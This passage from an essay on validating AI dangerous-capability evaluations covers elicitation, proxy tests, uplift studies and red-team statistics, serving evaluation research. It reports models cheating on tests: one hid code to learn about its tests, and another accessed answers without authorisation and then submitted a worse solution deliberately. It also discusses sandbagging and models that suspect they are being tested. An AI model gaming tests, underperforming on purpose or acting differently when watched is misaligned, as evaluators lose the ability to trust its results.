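The increase may not occur in every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce one, or the increase may depend on something particular to o3. A developer would have to run the measurement on its own model to find out whether the increase occurs there.

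### Tools, attempts and fine-tuning

Elicitation can change a model's score without changing the model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type in the hacking test CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

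In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might rely less on scaffolding because developers would train them to work as agents. But scaffolding was still a key factor in the AI Security Institute's first report on trends in AI, according to the trade body techUK.

Elicitation can also change which model comes out ahead. In an invented example, one model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while another has a 40 per cent chance on each problem at every attempt. With k independent attempts, the second model's expected score is

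1 − (1 − 0.4)^k

| Attempts per problem | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 78% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% |

Which column matters more depends on the harm. Someone breaking into a computer can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again, so the score after many attempts is more relevant. In a biology laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and a beginner may not recognise a failure, so the score on the first attempt is a better guide.

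The score after many attempts can also indicate what further training could achieve. Reinforcement learning largely turns problems that a model solves occasionally into ones it solves reliably. Kang and colleagues found that performance over many attempts, and how well a model predicted unseen worked solutions, were better predictors of the score after reinforcement learning than the usual score was, raising the R-squared by up to 0.5. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning a model might therefore learn more from a hundred attempts per question than from one, although the study covered only maths.

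### Why a low score says little after weak elicitation

Success at a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't elicit it. Failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when the testers were more likely to elicit it from a model that had it.

For example, suppose that testers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If their methods would reveal the ability in only 5 per cent of models that have it, a failed test lowers the chance to

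0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

If the methods would reveal the capability 90 per cent of the time, the same failure to find it lowers the chance that the model has it to about 9 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way of knowing how likely their methods are to reveal a capability, because a better technique may always turn up later. A low score therefore sets no upper limit on what a model can do.

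To assess the risk of misuse, testers don't need a strict upper limit on a model's abilities, since they only have to be better than attackers at bringing them out. They may have the advantage with a closed model if the developer gives them a version without safety training and lets them fine-tune it. They lose most of that advantage if the model is open or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about AI systems that pursue harmful goals on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

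The same uncertainty affects safety training. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or to stop giving answers on a dangerous subject, its score on a hazard test will fall. The model may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped showing it in response to ordinary requests. If the ability remains, the lower score can still mean less harm from a closed model, provided the developer notices and blocks people who try to get round the training. It means much less for an open model, because users can retrain it out of the developer's sight. Testers can learn more by trying to restore the ability with the resources an attacker would have, and reporting the score before and after.

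### Models that suspect a test

Testers also need a model to behave in a test as it would in use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

The figure doesn't show whether suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour. That is hard to determine because only 40 of every 1,000 cases remain for comparison, and those may be unusual in other ways. Testers would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so just as often, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide, but if it rarely does, good test results could depend on the suspicion.

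Errors in tests of behaviour are likely to make a model look safer than it is, while errors in tests of ability can overstate or understate what it can do. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its submissions to learn about the tests it would face, which could have raised its score without any greater skill at the task. They also describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

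Barnett and Thiergart note that fine-tuning can counter a model's deliberate underperformance where people can supply examples of success. This doesn't work for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody has the examples.

Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of these cases. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was aware of a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When a prompt stated that graders and users preferred different things, some models recognised this as a test of reward-seeking. One chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the graders' and users' preferences through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt, to give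 the model less reason to suspect a test.

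## What can justify a proxy for a harm that cannot be tested directly?

Trial-level validation needs outcome data, but there are none for a catastrophic attack carried out with AI help, and nobody could ethically run a trial to produce them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate risk as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm from each success. For cybercrime, researchers can check all three against records of real attacks. For a sophisticated biological attack, attempts are close to zero, nobody has observed a complete success in modern times, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the three numbers, but they have no data with which to correct them.

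### Ruling danger out

For a proxy to rule out danger, success at it must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify*. A model that fails the proxy then can't do the dangerous task either, provided the testers have brought out its full ability. This argument doesn't require the score to predict how much harm a model would do, so it would still hold after many of the changes between model generations.

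Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through such an argument about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and concentrates on the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The developer then turns each scenario into exercises and tries to show that the model doesn't raise an attacker to the level of a more skilled one.

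A proxy is easier to defend for misuse by people than for AI systems acting alone. To test for misuse, testers have to know the routes that human attackers could find, and they can hire experts who know the field as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart think that may be possible, though hard when the attacker is a state. An autonomous system might notice a route that no human has considered, which might not require any of the skills tested.

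One unforeseen route is enough to defeat the argument. Suppose an attacker can enter a network either by exploiting a software flaw or by sending a deceptive email. If the two chances are independent,

chance of entry = 1 − (1 − chance by flaw) × (1 − chance by email)

If a model fails every exercise on software flaws, it may add nothing to an attacker's chance of getting in through one. But if its phishing emails work 30 per cent of the time, the attacker still gets in at least 30 per cent of the time. The exercises correctly measured the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the attacker didn't need that ability. Adding an email test would cover this route, but the tests would again be insufficient if someone found another.

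Goemans and colleagues accept that developers can't list novel attacks in advance. They propose monitoring for them after release and revising the safety argument when one appears. That is reasonable for attacks that start small, but monitoring may not detect a catastrophic attack until the harm has already happened.

To rule out severe harm from an AI system acting alone, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the required abilities. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found that the company had not shown that such stealth is necessary. The reviewers gave two accidents as counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers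 and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and neither that loss nor the CrowdStrike outage involved anyone pursuing a hidden goal. But the outage shows that one change made through an ordinary privileged channel can cause severe harm without stealth, so a misaligned system with the same access might not need stealth either.

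### Validating a proxy on safer tasks

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose validating a proxy on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Experts would rate every task on features such as complexity, required knowledge and how easily others could detect it. Researchers would measure uplift on the proxy and on the similar tasks. They would extend the results to the dangerous task only if the proxy predicted uplift well enough on tasks outside the original analysis, for example with an R-squared above 0.25.

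An R-squared of 0.25 is a low standard, because the typical prediction error is only 13 per cent smaller than if researchers ignored the proxy and always guessed the average. In the paper's appendix, the recommended standard is instead a correlation of 0.25, which is an R-squared of about 0.06 and reduces the error by 3 per cent. For drugs, the German agency IQWiG wants to be confident that the correlation exceeds 0.85.

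Raising the standard would still leave a gap. Every task in the validation is safe, so the data can't show whether the relationship changes when the task is dangerous. In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy task is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to acquire materials with harmful uses. The two tasks' ratings differ by at most 0.2 on the 14 features that describe thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four that describe risk.

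In the example, this proxy has an 88 per cent chance of being valid, but the formula's coefficients are only illustrative. With the same coefficients, a proxy with no similarity to the target would have a 68 per cent chance. Vaccaro and colleagues say that researchers would have to estimate the real coefficients from data.

They also want to avoid a large human study for every release, so they propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

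U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from models they had already tested with people. For a minor new version, they would enter its benchmark scores into the formula and run a human study only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

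The prediction assumes that the coefficients also hold for the new model. Schultzberg's general version of this assumption is that past changes and the new one are independent draws from the same class. A light update made with the same methods plausibly meets this condition. The assumption fails when the new version is more than a minor update, because a new training method or tool can change how much uplift corresponds to each point of the proxy score.

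A rough calculation from Anterola and colleagues' figures shows that a prediction based on test scores can be wrong. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35 per cent on a virology test and had an uplift ratio of 1.82. Opus 4.5 scored about 38 per cent and had a ratio of 1.97. A line through these two points predicts a ratio of about 2.17 for Opus 4.6, which scored about 42 per cent, but its evaluators judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. Two points are far too few to test the method fairly, and the trials were small. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the trial and given less help than it could.

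More data would help, but Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies contains only nine uplift ratios, measured on different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone has ratios of 1.32, 1.5 and 2.1. A regression on several benchmarks would have almost as many coefficients as data points.

### Measuring a nearer outcome

Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled study instead of predicting it, and repeat the study when the class of model changes. Uplift is still only a surrogate for harm. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, cautions that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, some earlier studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

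Small studies are a poor basis for claims of safety. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with one of two models. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Citing the small sample and an outlier, the report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But a small sample is a reason to draw no conclusion, and the comparison couldn't measure uplift over working without a model because everyone in it used one.

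Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a study have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. A developer could then claim safety only if the results excluded an uplift of that size. They use a fivefold uplift as their example, which seems too high. Anthropic has used a twofold uplift as a warning signal, and a study designed to detect a fivefold uplift could easily miss a twofold one.

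Under accelerated approval, the FDA approves drugs based on surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, with a confirmatory trial to follow. This is one way to act before the evidence is complete. An AI developer could likewise release a model based on its benchmark scores, on condition that an uplift study followed. (The comparison with AI is the author's own.)

In medicine, the second step is often late. The National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023) reports an analysis by Joseph Ross of studies that the FDA required between 2009 and 2012. Companies had completed and reported only 30 per cent of the confirmatory trials within five years, and about two thirds after eight. Ross thought that starting the trial before approval was probably the most important factor in finishing on time, and a law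 passed in late 2022 lets the FDA require this. The case for such a rule is stronger for AI, because developers replace models so quickly that results this late would describe an obsolete one.

Two differences weaken the comparison. A confirmatory drug trial can count deaths, but an uplift study ends well before any harm could occur. The FDA can also withdraw a drug that fails that trial, though companies usually withdraw it themselves. Nobody can withdraw an open model from people who have already downloaded it, so its uplift study would have to finish before release.

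### What a clean test result can prove

Developers often report that a red team, whose job is to provoke harmful behaviour, found none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. If a model responds harmfully to a fraction p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and gives the number of prompts needed to reduce the chance of a falsely clean result to 5 per cent.

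| True rate of harmful responses | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Existing tests are large enough for common harms. If a test of 520 prompts finds no harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.57 per cent. But the same result barely helps to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. If both were equally likely before the test, the higher rate would still have about a 44 per cent chance of being the true one afterwards.

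In practice the numbers are worse, because many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 versions and responses to those versions have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

For rare harms, Kaur recommends better elicitation over more prompts. Suppose a skilled red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If a model has an even chance of being dangerous, one failed campaign lowers that chance to 10 per cent. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failure lowers the chance only to 40 per cent. Testers therefore need the success rates against both dangerous and acceptable models, but they usually report only how often their attacks succeed.

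Testers can estimate how often a method exposes models with a dangerous capability by trying it on a positive control, a model they know has that capability. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's complaint that testers can't tell how likely their methods are to reveal a capability. A positive control doesn't work if the new model recognises tests and the control doesn't, or if no model has yet shown the capability.

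Kaur's sample sizes also don't make the test a valid surrogate, because a clean result limits how high the rate of harm could be only on prompts like those in the test. However many prompts the testers try, applying that limit to real use requires an assumption that links the test prompts to real use.

### Would these standards block all evaluation?

These standards apply to a test that a developer cites as evidence of safety, and hardly any test for catastrophic harm meets them. A test that does not meet them can still be worth running. An unvalidated proxy can be a good reason for caution, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

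If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's decision rule allows release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. A weak proxy that leaves a 5 per cent chance of danger is then enough to justify a delay, but a developer that starts from even odds needs evidence strong enough to cut them a hundredfold before it can release.

Anthropic acted on an unvalidated proxy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could not rule out the need because the model scored so far above its predecessor on tests. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.

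Once every new model triggers the same precaution, however, the proxy no longer helps to tell models apart. Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It is harder to decide whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, and Anthropic is again ruling that danger out. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this second threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept its existing biological safeguards on the version for general use. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for this threshold in May 2026, before either model came out.

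Barnett and Thiergart want developers to run evaluations even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but they also want regulators to be able to halt development in that case. They see no current way to justify those assumptions for autonomous systems, so their rule could stop a good deal of AI development. The objection is a strong one against giving regulators that power, but not against testing.

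### When to validate a proxy again

The justification for a proxy can expire. Reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument ask developers to state how long a safety case remains valid and what would invalidate it. They point out that developers are deliberately building some of the abilities that the case relies on a model lacking, because they make products more useful.

Developers often carry a judgement over from one model to the next. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. This is sensible for closely related models, but after a long chain of such comparisons, the newest model can be very different from the last one whose uplift was measured in a study.

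A change of users can matter as much as a change of model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that lone attackers mainly gain information from AI, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on it. States may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest gain could have greater consequences.

The author inferred the list below from the evidence in this section and the two before it. No source contains the full list.

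| Change | Assumption that may fail | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method, or much more reinforcement learning | A point of score brings the same uplift as before | An uplift study |
| A new architecture | Short questions predict performance on long tasks | Tests on long tasks, then an uplift study if the results diverge from the old scores |
| New tools, or many more attempts per task | Testers use the model as attackers would | The capability tests, with the new tools and attempts |
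| Scores near the maximum, or above those of any model in past uplift studies | The old relationship continues at higher scores | A harder test and an uplift study |
| Release to new users, or as an open model | Uplift is the same for everyone with access | An uplift study with the new users, before any open release |
| More frequent suspicion of being tested | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | The comparison with a positive control |
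| Outside technology that removes a practical obstacle, such as automated laboratories | Attackers still fail at the stages nobody tests | The list of routes to harm |
| An incident or red team that reveals a new route | Success on the proxy is necessary for the harm | The whole rule-out argument |

Suppose a developer has run an uplift study on a model and now plans two updates. One lightly retrains the model, with the same methods, to write in a friendlier tone. No row applies, so the developer can rely on the regression and a spot check. The other leaves the model unchanged but lets it place orders with an automated laboratory. Its scores on knowledge tests won't change, so a rule based on those scores wouldn't require a new study. Because the update gives the model a new tool and removes a practical obstacle, the developer should rerun the capability tests with the tool and revise the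 list of routes to harm before release. If the revised list includes a route that the old uplift study didn't cover, the developer should run a new study.
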